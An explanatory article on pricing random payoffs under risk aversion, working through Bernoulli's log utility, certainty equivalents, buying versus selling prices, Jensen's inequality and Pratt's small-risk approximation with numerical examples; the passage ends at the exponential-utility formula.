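# Indifference prices and certainty equivalents under log utility: how much a risk-averse agent should pay for a random payoff

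## What is a certainty equivalent, and why is it less than the average payoff?

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed payoff that a person values as much as the gamble. Economists use it to price things with uncertain payoffs, such as a lottery ticket or a cargo at sea. For anyone who dislikes risk, the certainty equivalent is lower than the average payoff, and so is the indifference price, at which the person is equally happy to trade or not. The gap depends on the person's wealth and on how quickly the value of extra money falls as wealth grows. In one of the earliest mathematical accounts of this decline, which is still used, the usefulness of wealth grows like its logarithm.

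### The poor man's ticket

A random payoff, X, is a list of possible amounts of money, each with a probability. Its expected value, E[X], is the average of those amounts weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays 100 or nothing with equal chance has an expected value of ½·100 + ½·0 = 50. Early probability theorists thought the ticket was worth this average, no matter who held it.

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued against that rule in a Latin paper of 1738, which Louise Sommer translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). In his example, a very poor man gets a lottery ticket that will pay 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal chance, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought that the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. If both judgements are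 right, the ticket's value depends on who owns it, and a formula that uses only the prizes and their probabilities must be wrong for someone.

The old rule ignored who receives the money. A ducat has the same price for everyone, but its utility, the good it does its owner, depends on the owner's circumstances. A thousand ducats do more for a pauper than for a rich man. By selling, the poor man swaps an even chance of 20,000 ducats for a certain 9,000, giving up 1,000 on average. But the first 9,000 would do more for him than the next 11,000, so an even chance of 20,000 can easily be worth less to him than a certain 9,000.

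### Utility of final wealth

Calculating this requires a utility function, u, which assigns a number to each level of final wealth. Final wealth is what the agent has after the draw, W + X, where W is the agent's wealth without the payoff X. The agent ranks gambles by their expected utility, E[u(W + X)], which is the average of these numbers. Levin's lecture notes, *Choice under Uncertainty* (2006), call u the "Bernoulli utility function", as textbooks commonly do, to distinguish it from expected utility.

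Bernoulli had the whole procedure already. Take the utility of each possible outcome, average these utilities over all the equally likely cases, and then ask what sure gain would give that same utility. The answer is the value of the gamble. In modern notation the certainty equivalent, C, is the level of final wealth that solves

u(C) = E[u(W + X)].

If more wealth is always better and u has no jumps, exactly one C does this. The owner of the payoff should exchange it for any sum that leaves them with more than C and refuse any sum that leaves them with less. The selling price, the least the owner should accept, is therefore S = C − W.

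The term "certainty equivalent" can refer to either C or S. *The Economics of Uncertainty and Insurance* (Bonanno, 2019) defines it as the sum of money that is just as good as a given lottery. That sum is C if the lottery's outcomes are levels of wealth, and S if they are gains on top of existing wealth. The two always differ by W, so either usage is fine as long as it is clear which is meant.

### Why a bent curve lowers the price

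Bonanno calls a person risk-averse towards a gamble if they would rather have its expected value for sure, risk-neutral if they are indifferent between the two, and risk-loving if they prefer the gamble. In his view, none of these attitudes is more rational than another, just as preferring coffee is no more rational than preferring tea. Bernoulli, by contrast, held that anyone who stakes any part of their fortune on a fair game acts irrationally. This disagreement doesn't affect how C is calculated, because the calculation takes the agent's utility function as given.

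Risk aversion shows up in the shape of u. A function is strictly concave if the straight line joining any two points of its graph, the chord, runs below the graph between them. In symbols, for any two different wealth levels x and y and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1,

u(px + (1 − p)y) > p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y).

A concave utility function u keeps rising as wealth grows, but less and less steeply. If the second derivative of u exists and is negative everywhere, u is concave.

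Suppose an agent with square-root utility, one of Bonanno's standard examples, has W = 100 and owns the ticket that pays 100 or nothing with equal probability. Final wealth will be 100 or 200, with utilities √100 = 10 and √200 ≈ 14.14, so expected utility is about 12.07. On a graph, this is the height of the chord's midpoint, directly above the average final wealth of 150. The utility curve is higher there, at √150 ≈ 12.25, so the agent would prefer a certain wealth of 150 to keeping the ticket. The certain wealth that is exactly as good as keeping the ticket has a utility of 12.07, so it is 12.07² ≈ 145.71. The ticket is therefore worth 45.71 to this owner, less than its average payoff of 50.

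The shortfall, which is the payoff's average minus its indifference price, is called the risk premium. Measured at the selling price, it is 50 − 45.71 = 4.29 here. Bonanno uses the premium to compare people's risk aversion. In one example, Ann and Bob each have 6,000 and each face an even chance of losing it all or doubling it. If Ann would give up at most 900 to avoid the gamble and Bob at most 500, Ann is more risk-averse than Bob, at least towards this gamble. A risk-neutral person would give up nothing, because their utility function is a straight line. The chord and the graph then coincide, and the old rule of pricing by the average holds as a special case.

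The picture has only two outcomes in it, but the conclusion holds for any number. This is Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician J. L. W. V. Jensen. For a concave u and uncertain final wealth W + X, the inequality reads

E[u(W + X)] ≤ u(E[W + X]).

Jensen (1906), in *Sur les fonctions convexes et les inégalités entre les valeurs moyennes*, proved his inequality by starting with a coin flip. He called a function concave if its value midway between two points is at least the average of its values at those points. A gamble with four equally likely outcomes is a coin flip between two coin flips, so applying the definition twice proves the inequality for it. Further doubling extends the proof to 8 outcomes, 16, and so on.

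For a number of outcomes n that is not a power of two, Jensen had a neat trick. Let m be the average of the n outcomes, and pad the list with copies of m until its length N is a power of two. The padding leaves the average at m, so the inequality already proved gives

N·u(m) ≥ u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ) + (N − n)·u(m).

Subtracting the copies of u(m) from both sides leaves n·u(m) ≥ u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ), which is the claim for n equally likely outcomes. Listing an outcome several times gives it a larger probability, which extends the result to any probabilities that are fractions. If u is continuous, a limiting argument then extends it to all probabilities.

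The left side of Jensen's inequality is u(C) by definition, so u(C) ≤ u(E[W + X]). Since u rises with wealth, C is at most the average final wealth, E[W + X]. Subtracting W from both shows that S is at most E[X]. If u is strictly concave and the payoff is uncertain, C and S are strictly below these limits. The converse also holds, as Levin states that an agent is risk-averse exactly when u is concave.

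Knowing that an agent is risk-averse is not enough to predict what they will choose. Bonanno compares 28 for certain with an even chance of 10 or 50, which averages 30, and points out that some risk-averse people will take the 28 and others the gamble. To calculate a price, we need to choose a specific utility function.

### Bernoulli's logarithm

Bernoulli derived his utility function from the hypothesis that a very small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already has. An extra coin therefore matters half as much to someone twice as rich.

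He supported this by comparing two men who live off their fortunes. One has 100,000 ducats and earns 5,000 ducats a year from them. The other has 100,000 half-ducats and earns 5,000 half-ducats a year. Bernoulli took it as clear that a ducat means to the richer man what a half-ducat means to the poorer. Since one ducat is two half-ducats, gaining a ducat gives the poorer man twice as much utility as it gives the richer man. Bernoulli presented the hypothesis as highly probable, not proven, and he allowed for exceptions. For example, a prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value a further gain more than a poorer man does.

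Written as an equation, with x for the person's fortune, dx for a tiny gain, dy for the utility it brings and b for a positive constant, the hypothesis is

dy = b·dx/x.

Adding up these tiny increments from a starting fortune a to a larger fortune x gives

y = b·ln(x/a),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The constants b and a have no effect on any price. Put this function into the definition of C and the equation becomes b·ln(C/a) = E[b·ln((W + X)/a)]. Dividing by b and adding ln a to both sides removes them. One may as well write u(w) = ln w, which is log utility.

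Under log utility, equal ratios of wealth change utility by equal amounts. Going from 100 to 200 adds ln 2, about 0.69, and so does going from 200 to 400. Going from 100 to 50 subtracts the same amount, so for a person with 100, losing 50 lowers utility as much as gaining 100 raises it. At wealth w, the slope of log utility is 1/w and the second derivative is −1/w², which is negative at every level of wealth, so the function is strictly concave and everything said about chords applies to it.

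The logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, so W + X has to stay above zero. Bernoulli saw little difficulty in this because he counted earning power as part of a person's wealth. A beggar who collects ten ducats a year would be unlikely to take fifty to give up begging for good. If the least he would accept is a hundred, Bernoulli would count his wealth as a hundred ducats, though people would ordinarily say he owns nothing.

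### The geometric mean

With u(w) = ln w the definition of the certainty equivalent reads ln C = E[ln(W + X)]. Undoing the logarithm gives

C = exp(E[ln(W + X)]).

The exponential of an average logarithm is a geometric mean, so under log utility the certainty equivalent is the geometric mean of final wealth. If the payoff takes the values x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the same formula becomes a product of powers:

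C = (W + x₁)^p₁ · (W + x₂)^p₂ · … · (W + xₙ)^pₙ.

Bernoulli described this calculation in words. He added each possible gain to the fortune already held, raised each total to the power of the number of cases in which it occurs, and multiplied the results. He then took the root whose degree is the total number of cases and subtracted the original fortune. The result is S, the value of the gamble to its owner.

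For the ticket that pays 100 or nothing, and an owner with W = 100, there are two equally likely cases. The recipe calls for a square root:

C = √(100 · 200) ≈ 141.42, and S ≈ 141.42 − 100 = 41.42.

The ticket pays 50 on average, so the risk premium at the selling price is 8.58, exactly twice the premium under the square-root function. This fits Bonanno's comparison of the two functions, in which the logarithm is the more risk-averse.

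When the outcomes are not equally likely, C is the product of the possible wealth levels, each raised to the power of its probability. Suppose the owner has 100 besides the ticket, which pays 100 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. Then C is 200^(1/4) · 100^(3/4), or about 118.92, so the owner should ask at least 18.92 for a ticket whose average payoff is 25.

For log utility, C is the geometric mean of final wealth, so it falls short of the average by a much older theorem: the geometric mean of positive numbers is never greater than their ordinary average. Jensen started from Cauchy's proof of that theorem and recovered a weighted version of it by applying his general inequality to the logarithm.

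Bernoulli's warning against fair games rests on the same arithmetic. A player with 100 ducats stakes 50 on an even chance, and will end with 50 or 150. The average is 100, the amount the player started with, but the geometric mean is √(50 · 150), a little under 87. Playing is therefore as bad for the player as a certain loss of more than 13 ducats. For a player who starts with 200 and stakes the same 50, the equivalent loss is only slightly more than 6.

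The recipe also agrees with both of Bernoulli's judgements about the 20,000-ducat ticket if we assume that the poor man has 1,000 ducats and the rich man has 100,000. The ticket is worth √(1,000 · 21,000) − 1,000, or about 3,583 ducats, to the poor man, so he should gladly sell it for 9,000. If the rich man buys it for 9,000, he will end up with either 91,000 or 111,000 ducats. The geometric mean of those amounts is about 100,504, which is more than he has now, so he should buy.

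In Bonanno's example, two risk-averse people disagree over whether 28 for certain is better than an even chance of 10 or 50. They can disagree even if both have log utility, because their other wealth may differ. To someone with other wealth of 10, the gamble is worth √(20 · 60) − 10 ≈ 24.64, so they prefer the sure 28. To someone with other wealth of 100, it is worth √(110 · 150) − 100 ≈ 28.45, so they prefer the gamble.

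Each value of S above is the least an owner should accept for the payoff. As Bernoulli remarked, the most that someone without the payoff should pay for it is somewhat different.

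## How do you calculate the most an agent should pay?

An owner who is thinking of selling a ticket compares keeping it with having its price in cash. A buyer compares having the ticket and less cash with having no ticket at all. Lewandowski (2013), in *Risk Attitudes, Buying and Selling Price for a Lottery and Simple Strategies*, writes these comparisons as two equations:

E[u(W + X)] = u(W + S)

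E[u(W + X − B)] = u(W).

S is still the selling price, and B is the buying price, the most a non-owner should pay. Experimenters usually call S "willingness to accept" and B "willingness to pay". Buying gives the agent a higher expected utility than keeping W if the price is below B, and a lower one if the price is above B.

### Why the price goes inside the expectation

The buyer pays B before the draw and gets no refund, so B reduces final wealth in every outcome. With the ticket that pays 100 or nothing, the buyer ends with W + 100 − B if it pays and W − B if it doesn't.

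The calculation has to subtract the price from the buyer's wealth in each outcome before taking the expected utility. Subtracting it from the ticket's value at the end would work if utility were linear in money, but under log utility the same payment lowers utility more when the ticket loses, because the buyer is poorer. Suppose a buyer with log utility and wealth W = 100 pays 40 for a ticket that pays either 100 or nothing. If the ticket pays nothing, the buyer has 60 instead of 100, so the payment lowers utility by ln(100/60) ≈ 0.51. If it pays 100, the buyer has 160 instead of 200, so the payment lowers utility by ln(200/160) ≈ 0.22.

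For the ticket, the buying equation under log utility is

½·ln(W − B) + ½·ln(W + 100 − B) = ln W.

Doubling both sides and undoing the logarithms gives

(W − B)(W + 100 − B) = W².

Let V = W − B be the money the buyer has left after paying. Then V² + 100V = W², and adding 2,500 to both sides turns the left side into a square: (V + 50)² = W² + 2,500. Wealth has to stay positive, so only the positive square root will do, and

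B = W + 50 − √(W² + 2,500).

At W = 100, the buying price is 150 − 111.80 = 38.20. The buyer ends with 61.80 or 161.80, and the geometric mean of these is 100, the buyer's initial wealth. Someone who already owns the payoff and has 100 in other wealth should sell it for no less than 41.42. The risk premium is 11.80 at the buying price and 8.58 at the selling price.

The two prices also differ under square-root utility. A buyer with 100 should pay up to 43.75, compared with the selling price of 45.71. Paying 43.75 leaves the buyer with 56.25 or 156.25. The square roots of these are 7.5 and 12.5, which average 10, the square root of 100.

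### Is there always exactly one such price?

Raising the price b lowers final wealth in every outcome, so the buyer's expected utility, E[u(W + X − b)], falls as b rises, without jumps if u is continuous. It can therefore equal u(W) at only one price.

If b equals the smallest payoff, the buyer can't lose and might gain, so expected utility is above u(W). If b equals the average payoff, E[X], final wealth averages W but is still uncertain, so by Jensen's inequality a buyer with strictly concave utility has an expected utility below u(W). Expected utility therefore crosses u(W) somewhere in between, which means B is more than the smallest payoff and less than the average. Lewandowski proves the same bounds for S. If the payoff is certain, both prices equal the payoff.

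This argument needs a small repair for log utility, because a poor buyer may be unable to pay the average and still have positive wealth in the worst outcome. Someone with W = 10 can't pay 50 for the ticket. But as the price climbs towards W plus the smallest payoff, wealth in the worst outcome shrinks to zero and its logarithm falls without limit. Expected utility must then drop below ln W before the price gets there. So B still exists, and it has a second ceiling:

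B < W + (smallest payoff).

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) stress in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* that this ceiling holds however large the other prizes are. The ticket's smallest payoff is zero, so a log-utility agent never pays their whole wealth for it. The buyer with 10 should pay at most 9.01. If a ticket guarantees at least 20, the same buyer's ceiling is 30, which is more than they have, so they might need to pay part of the price after the draw.

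Square-root utility doesn't guarantee that a buying price exists, because the square root of zero is zero. Lewandowski (2014), in *Buying and selling price for risky lotteries and expected utility theory*, finds that the same 100-or-nothing ticket has a buying price under square-root utility only if the buyer's wealth is at least 25. For example, someone with 16 has a utility of √16 = 4 without the ticket. Paying all 16 for it leaves them with either nothing or 100, which has an expected utility of ½·√100 = 5. They are better off buying the ticket even at the highest price they can pay, so the equation has no solution.

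### A procedure for any payoff

Tickets with more than two outcomes rarely give a neat formula. But because expected utility falls steadily as the price rises, one can trap B between two prices and keep halving the gap. This is the bisection method. For log utility it goes like this:

1. Set "low" to the smallest payoff. Set "high" to the average payoff or to W plus the smallest payoff, whichever is less.
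2. Let b be the midpoint between low and high.
3. Work out final wealth, W + X − b, for each outcome. Raise each of these amounts to the power of its probability and multiply the results to get the geometric mean, G.
4. If G is above W, the price b is still attractive, so replace low with b. If G is below W, replace high with b.
5. Go back to step 2 until low and high are as close together as you need.

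For another utility function, compare E[u(W + X − b)] with u(W) in step 4 instead, after checking that a solution exists.

Take a ticket that pays nothing with probability 1/2, 50 with probability 1/4 and 150 with probability 1/4. It averages 50, like the original ticket. For a buyer with 100,

G = (100 − b)^(1/2) · (150 − b)^(1/4) · (250 − b)^(1/4).

The search starts between 0 and 50.

| Low | High | Trial price b | G | Next move |
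|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 112.15 | raise low |
| 25 | 50 | 37.5 | 98.30 | lower high |
| 25 | 37.5 | 31.25 | 105.26 | raise low |
| 31.25 | 37.5 | 34.375 | 101.79 | raise low |
| 34.375 | 37.5 | 35.9375 | 100.05 | raise low |
| 35.9375 | 37.5 | 36.71875 | 99.18 | lower high |

After six trials, B must lie between 35.94 and 36.72. Thirteen trials narrow the range to less than 0.01 and give B = 35.98. You can calculate the selling price S directly, without a search, because it is not inside the expectation. It is (100² · 150 · 250)^(1/4) − 100, or about 39.16.

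### How the two prices fit together

Suppose a buyer with wealth W pays exactly B(W), the buying price at that wealth. The buyer now owns the payoff, has W − B(W) in other wealth and, by the definition of B, has an expected utility of u(W). What is the least this new owner should accept for the payoff? The sale has to bring their wealth back to W, which takes exactly B(W). So

B(W) = S(W − B(W)).

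The argument also runs in reverse. An owner with other wealth W who sells at S(W) has W + S(W) in cash, which is just as good as the position they gave up. Paying S(W) to get the payoff back would return them to that position, so it is the most they should pay:

S(W) = B(W + S(W)).

Lewandowski proves both identities from the definitions, and they hold for any increasing utility function for which the prices exist. The ticket illustrates both. An owner with other wealth of 61.80 has a certainty equivalent of √(61.80 · 161.80) ≈ 100, so they would sell at 100 − 61.80 = 38.20. A buyer with 100 should pay the same amount. An owner with other wealth of 100 who sells for 41.42 then has 141.42. At that wealth, the formula for B gives a buying price of 191.42 − √22,500 = 191.42 − 150 = 41.42.

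The identities explain why the buyer's price is lower here. After the purchase, a buyer who started with 100 owns the ticket and has only 61.80 in other wealth. Under log utility, poorer owners ask less for the same ticket, so the buyer values it less than an owner with 100 in other wealth.

They also let one find buying prices without solving any equation, since B at one wealth is S at another. One starts with the amount the buyer will have left after paying, say 75. The selling price at a wealth of 75 is √(75 · 175) − 75 ≈ 39.56. A buyer left with 75 after paying 39.56 must have started with 114.56, so 39.56 is the buying price at a wealth of 114.56. Repeating this for other amounts gives a table of buying prices.

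Lewandowski uses the identities to show that a dealer can't make money by trading the ticket back and forth with an agent whose buying and selling prices differ. If someone with 100 buys the ticket from the dealer for 38.20, they should then refuse to sell it back for less than 38.20. If the dealer charges less, the buyer has more money left and should still ask at least 38.20 for it. The dealer can't gain by buying first either. An owner with 100 should sell only for 41.42 or more, and after selling for 41.42 should pay no more than that to get the ticket back. If the dealer pays 50, the seller has 150 and should pay at most 41.89 to recover it. Extra wealth raises the buying price, but always by less than the increase in wealth.

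### Paying the owner's price

The easiest mistake is to calculate S and pay it. A buyer with 100 who pays S = 41.42 for the ticket ends with 58.58 or 158.58. The geometric mean of those two amounts is 96.38, so the purchase is as bad for the buyer as losing 3.62 for certain.

Modesti (2024) makes this mistake in *On Specimen Theoriae Novae de Mensura Sortis of Daniel Bernoulli*, calling Bernoulli's value of a gamble "the maximum price that can be accepted". That value is the owner's price, S, which is more than a buyer should pay for a ticket like this one.

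A cruder version takes the logarithms of the prizes alone and ignores the agent's wealth, so it gives the selling price for an owner with no other wealth. An older text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* applies it to a coin game whose prizes start at $2 and keep doubling. The average logarithm corresponds to $4, and the entry concludes that a rational gambler would pay any sum below that. But a buyer with almost no money should pay barely more than $2, the smallest prize, because paying any more could wipe them out.

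Confusing the two prices is harmless for a rich buyer. For someone with a fortune of 10,000, both prices of the 100-or-nothing ticket are close to 49.88 and differ by less than a thousandth of a unit. Bernoulli allowed readers to treat the two as equal when the person's fortune is large.

### Weighing the stake against the prize

Another mistake is to compare the utility lost by paying with the average utility gained from the prize, measuring both from W. For the ticket and a buyer with 100, this comparison gives a price p that solves

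ln 100 − ln(100 − p) = ½·(ln 200 − ln 100),

so p = 100 − 100/√2 ≈ 29.29, well below the correct 38.20. The fault is on the right-hand side. A winner who has paid p goes from 100 − p to 200 − p, and never reaches 200. The logarithm is steeper at lower wealth, so for someone who has already paid, the prize adds more utility than the equation allows.

A buyer who follows this rule will pass up good deals. At a price of 35, they would refuse to buy, even though buying would leave them with either 65 or 165, a gamble worth as much to them as a certain 103.56.

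Under log utility, the rule's price is W·S/(W + S). This price makes no sense when the payoff is certain. A certain 100 has a selling price S of 100, so under the rule an agent with wealth W of 100 should pay at most 100 · 100/200 = 50 for it. Peters makes the same point in *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738* with a single dollar, which the rule prices at less than a dollar. He adds that the rule can make an agent refuse a ticket that costs less than its smallest prize, even though buying it guarantees a profit.

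Ole Peters, of the London Mathematical Laboratory, bases this criticism of Bernoulli on a passage in §7 of the 1738 paper. There Bernoulli says that a person should stake the sum whose loss would lower utility by as much as the possible gains raise it on average. His reason is that in a fair game the disutility of losing must equal the utility of winning. If the stake is the price of a ticket, this is the faulty rule, and it gives 29.29.

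Bernoulli quotes a 1728 letter in which the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer framed the problem in the same way, looking for the sum whose loss would cause as much pain as the hoped-for gain gives pleasure. Cramer took square roots of the amounts of money and ignored the player's wealth. His method therefore prices the 100-or-nothing ticket at 25 for everyone, since √25 = ½·√100.

Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, left open whether Bernoulli had made an error or meant what he wrote. A buyer who fears that the lottery is a scam might count the payment as a pure loss. Peters and Gell-Mann named the problem "Bernoulli's inconsistency". By their account, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected it in 1814 without mentioning the change. Peters, in *Doing a Laplace*, goes further, stating that Bernoulli did not compute the expected net change in utility.

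That last claim is wrong, as anyone can see from §19 of Bernoulli's paper. Pricing a coin game with doubling prizes, he gives an equation for the purchase price that amounts to

(W + x₁ − B)^p₁ · (W + x₂ − B)^p₂ · … = W,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the prizes and p₁, p₂ and so on their probabilities. This is the buying equation under log utility, with the price subtracted in every outcome. The correction credited to Laplace was already in the original. Bernoulli had also handled a similar case properly in §15, where a man considers insuring a merchant's cargo. There he adds the premium to the insurer's wealth whether the ship arrives or sinks.

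In *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738*, Peters accepts that the purchase equation in §19 is correct but reads it as a shortcut. He says Bernoulli found the rule of §7 too cumbersome here and used the equation to approximate it for people with large fortunes. But Bernoulli presents the equation with no condition on wealth, and then offers the owner's value, S, as the approximation for large fortunes.

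What, then, was §7 for? Bernoulli relies on it in §14, for a bet with two equally likely outcomes: the player either gains a or loses a stake x. He equates the utility of gaining a with the disutility of losing x, and obtains, for a player with wealth W,

x = W·a/(W + a).

A player with wealth W who stakes x to gain a gives up the stake only on losing, so final wealth is either W + a or W − x. Under log utility and an even chance of winning, the most the player should stake satisfies (W + a)(W − x) = W², which gives x = aW/(W + a). A player with 100 should risk at most 50 on an even chance of gaining 100.

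The formula also gives the ticket's price if a is the net gain. A buyer who pays 38.20 and wins is 61.80 better off, and 100 · 61.80/161.80 = 38.20. The price of 29.29 comes from applying the rule to a payment that the winner must also make.

So §7 makes sense if Bernoulli had in mind a bet at even chances in which only the loser pays, though even then his wording is too general. If the chance of winning is p, the utility gained by winning has weight p and the utility lost by losing has weight 1 − p, and these weights cancel only when p is one half. Peters is right that §7, as written, can't price a ticket, but Bernoulli never used it for that.

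## How does the price change with wealth?

Under log utility, the buying price of the ticket that pays 100 or nothing is B = W + 50 − √(W² + 2,500). An owner's selling price is S = √(W(W + 100)) − W.

| Wealth W | Selling price S | Buying price B | B as a share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.17 | 9.01 | 90% |
| 50 | 36.60 | 29.29 | 59% |
| 100 | 41.42 | 38.20 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 48.81 | 48.75 | 4.9% |
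| 10,000 | 49.88 | 49.88 | 0.5% |

Both prices rise with wealth, quickly at first and then very slowly. Raising wealth from 10 to 50 adds about 20 to the buying price, while raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 1.12. Neither price ever reaches the average payoff of 50, but Lewandowski proves that both converge to it as wealth grows. A very rich agent can therefore use the average payoff as a close approximation to either price.

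A very poor buyer, by contrast, should pay almost everything they have. Someone with 1 should pay up to 0.99, which leaves them with about 0.01 if the ticket loses and 100.01 if it wins. Their wealth falls or rises a hundredfold, and under log utility these changes cancel if they are equally likely. An owner with 1 in other wealth should sell for no less than 9.05, about nine times the buyer's maximum. Both prices approach zero as wealth does, but the ratio of S to B grows without limit.

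Under log utility, even a buyer with wealth of 10 has a buying price for a ticket that pays 100 or nothing. *Trading Prices When the Initial Wealth Is Random* (Zbăganu and Rădulescu, 2009) states that a buyer with log utility needs wealth of more than ¼ for a ticket that pays 1 or nothing, which would mean more than 25 for the ticket here, but that minimum applies to square-root utility.

### Pratt's approximation

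Few payoffs have a pricing formula as short as this ticket's. Pratt (1992), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, a paper first published in 1964, related the premium for a small risk to a simple measure of risk aversion. The derivation uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point w from its value, slope and curvature there:

u(w + ε) ≈ u(w) + ε·u'(w) + ½ε²·u''(w).

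The payoff X is the sum of its average, m, and a surprise, ε = X − m. The surprise averages zero, and the average of its square is the variance, σ². For the ticket, ε is 50 or −50, so σ² = 2,500.

Start with an owner, whose final wealth averages w = W + m. Let P = m − S be the risk premium at the selling price, so that selling leaves the owner with w − P. The selling price then solves

E[u(w + ε)] = u(w − P).

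On the left, the slope term vanishes because ε averages zero, which leaves u(w) + ½σ²·u''(w). On the right, P is small compared with the surprises, so its square is negligible and u(w) − P·u'(w) will do. Setting the two sides equal gives

P ≈ ½σ² · A(w), where A(w) = −u''(w)/u'(w).

A(w) is the agent's absolute risk aversion. Multiplying u by ten doesn't change any choice, but it makes the second derivative ten times larger. Dividing by the slope, which also becomes ten times larger, removes this effect. For log utility, A(w) = 1/w, so the premium is about σ²/(2w), the variance divided by twice the wealth.

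For a buyer, let Q = m − B be the premium at the buying price. The buyer's final wealth is W + Q + ε, and its expected utility must equal u(W). Expanding around W and dropping the square of Q gives Q·u'(W) + ½σ²·u''(W) ≈ 0, so Q ≈ ½σ²·A(W). Under log utility, the two prices are therefore

S ≈ m − σ²/(2(W + m)) and B ≈ m − σ²/(2W).

The owner's certainty equivalent and the buyer's indifference price differ only in the wealth at which we measure risk aversion. An owner's final wealth averages W + m, because the owner gets the payoff without paying for it. A buyer has to pay, so their final wealth averages only slightly more than W.

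For the ticket, the buyer's formula is B ≈ 50 − 1,250/W. At W = 1,000 it gives 48.75, which is correct to two decimal places. At W = 100 it gives 37.5, still close to the true 38.20. At W = 50 it gives 25 instead of 29.29, and at W = 25 it gives zero, although the buyer should pay up to 19.10. At W = 10 it gives −75, which would mean that the buyer would accept the ticket only if paid at least 75, even though the ticket can't lose money.

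The owner's formula is more accurate because W + m is larger than W. It gives 41.67 at W = 100, where the true price is 41.42, and 29.17 at W = 10, where the true price is 23.17.

### When can the approximation be trusted?

The expansion gives the absurd price of −75 because it replaces the utility curve with a parabola that matches it at W. For log utility, this parabola peaks at 2W and then falls, so more wealth beyond 2W lowers the approximate utility. For a buyer with 10, the peak is at 20, and winning 100 would take their wealth far past it.

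So the approximation is accurate only when deviations from the average payoff are small compared with wealth. If no outcome differs from the average by more than a tenth of the agent's wealth, the estimated premium under log utility is within about 8% of the true one. For the owner's formula, the relevant wealth is W + m.

A small variance does not guarantee that Pratt's estimate of the risk premium is accurate in relative terms. Ewald (2026), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, constructs a series of risks in which the possible loss stays the same size and only its probability shrinks. The variance falls to zero, but the ratio of the true premium to Pratt's estimate generally does not approach 1.

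Suppose an agent with log utility and wealth of 100 has one chance in a thousand of losing 90, and otherwise gains the 0.09 that makes the gamble fair. The standard deviation is only 2.85. The approximation puts the premium at 0.04, but the agent should pay up to 0.14 to avoid the gamble, about three and a half times as much. If the loss is rarer, the true premium and the estimate shrink in about the same proportion, so the relative error stays about the same.

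Pratt had ruled out such cases by assuming, as Ewald reports, that the average of |ε|³ becomes negligible compared with the variance as the risk shrinks. This holds if all the outcomes move closer to the average, but not if a distant outcome only becomes less likely. Normally distributed risks also meet the condition, because their average |ε|³ is proportional to σ³, which becomes negligible compared with σ² as σ shrinks. Ewald mistakenly thinks that they break it.

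The approximation makes the opposite error when the prize is large but unlikely. Suppose a ticket pays 1,000 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise, so its average payoff is again 50. For a buyer with wealth of 1,000, the approximation gives a price of 26.25, but the true buying price is 34.93. The approximation is too low because it deducts for variance without accounting for how much of that variance comes from a large gain. For payoffs like these, solving the buying equation by bisection is safer.

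### Why richer agents pay more

Under log utility, absolute risk aversion at wealth w is 1/w, so it falls as wealth rises. By Pratt's approximation, the premium for a given risk should fall too. But the approximation covers only small risks, and the table includes a buyer with wealth of 10 and a prize of 100.

Pratt also proved a result for risks of any size. *Risk and Choice* (Gollier, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) explains that "in the small" in his title refers to the approximation and "in the large" to comparisons of agents that hold for all risks. It adds that Kenneth Arrow independently developed the same measure of risk aversion, so economists often call it the Arrow-Pratt index.

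The proof treats a richer agent as a different person with less risk aversion. Suppose two agents have the same utility function u, but one is richer by d. When the poorer agent has wealth w, the richer one has utility v(w) = u(w + d). If absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, it is lower for v than for u at every w.

We can write u as a function of v, so that u(w) = k(v(w)). The slope of k is u'(w)/v'(w). The derivative of the logarithm of this slope with respect to w is v's absolute risk aversion minus u's, which is negative. So k gets flatter as v rises, which makes it concave. Under log utility, for example, the slope is (w + d)/w = 1 + d/w, which falls as w grows.

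Because k is concave, Jensen's inequality applies to it:

E[u(W + X)] = E[k(v(W + X))] < k(E[v(W + X)]).

The left side is u(W + S(W)) by the definition of the selling price. For the richer agent, the same definition gives E[v(W + X)] = v(W + S(W + d)), so the right side is u(W + S(W + d)). Since u rises with wealth, S(W) is less than S(W + d), which means the richer owner asks for more whatever the size of the risk.

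The result for buyers follows from the identity B(W) = S(W − B(W)), which means a buyer's price equals their selling price at the wealth left after paying. Suppose a richer buyer's price were no higher than a poorer buyer's. The richer buyer would then have more left after paying, so their selling price at that wealth would be higher than the poorer buyer's. Since that selling price equals their buying price, their buying price would also be higher, which contradicts the assumption. Lewandowski uses this argument to show that falling absolute risk aversion makes both prices rise with wealth.

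By the same identity, S is greater than B whenever B is positive, because the selling price is lower at lower wealth: B(W) = S(W − B(W)) < S(W).

If the payoff is a burden, B is negative and the order reverses, so B is greater than S. Suppose an agent with log utility and wealth of 100 faces an even chance of losing 50. They should pay up to 29.29 to get rid of this risk, so S = −29.29. If they didn't already face it, they should take it on for a payment of 28.08 or more, so B = −28.08. The second amount is smaller because the payment makes them richer, and so more willing to bear the risk.

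Falling absolute risk aversion can also be defined without derivatives. Nielsen (1997), in *Monotone Risk Aversion*, describes it as the property that an agent who accepts a gamble at one level of wealth accepts it at every higher level. This is equivalent to a premium that falls with wealth. One could therefore check for the property without knowing the agent's utility function, by offering the agent the same gambles before and after a change in wealth.

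### Exponential utility: one price at every wealth

If absolute risk aversion is a positive constant, a, the utility function is exponential:

u(w) = −e^(−aw).

Adding wealth multiplies this utility by a constant factor, since e^(−a(W + X)) = e^(−aW) · e^(−aX). The factor e^(−aW) appears on both sides of the selling equation and cancels. It cancels from the buying equation too, and both equations reduce to the same formula:

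S = B = −(1/a) · ln E[e^(−aX)].

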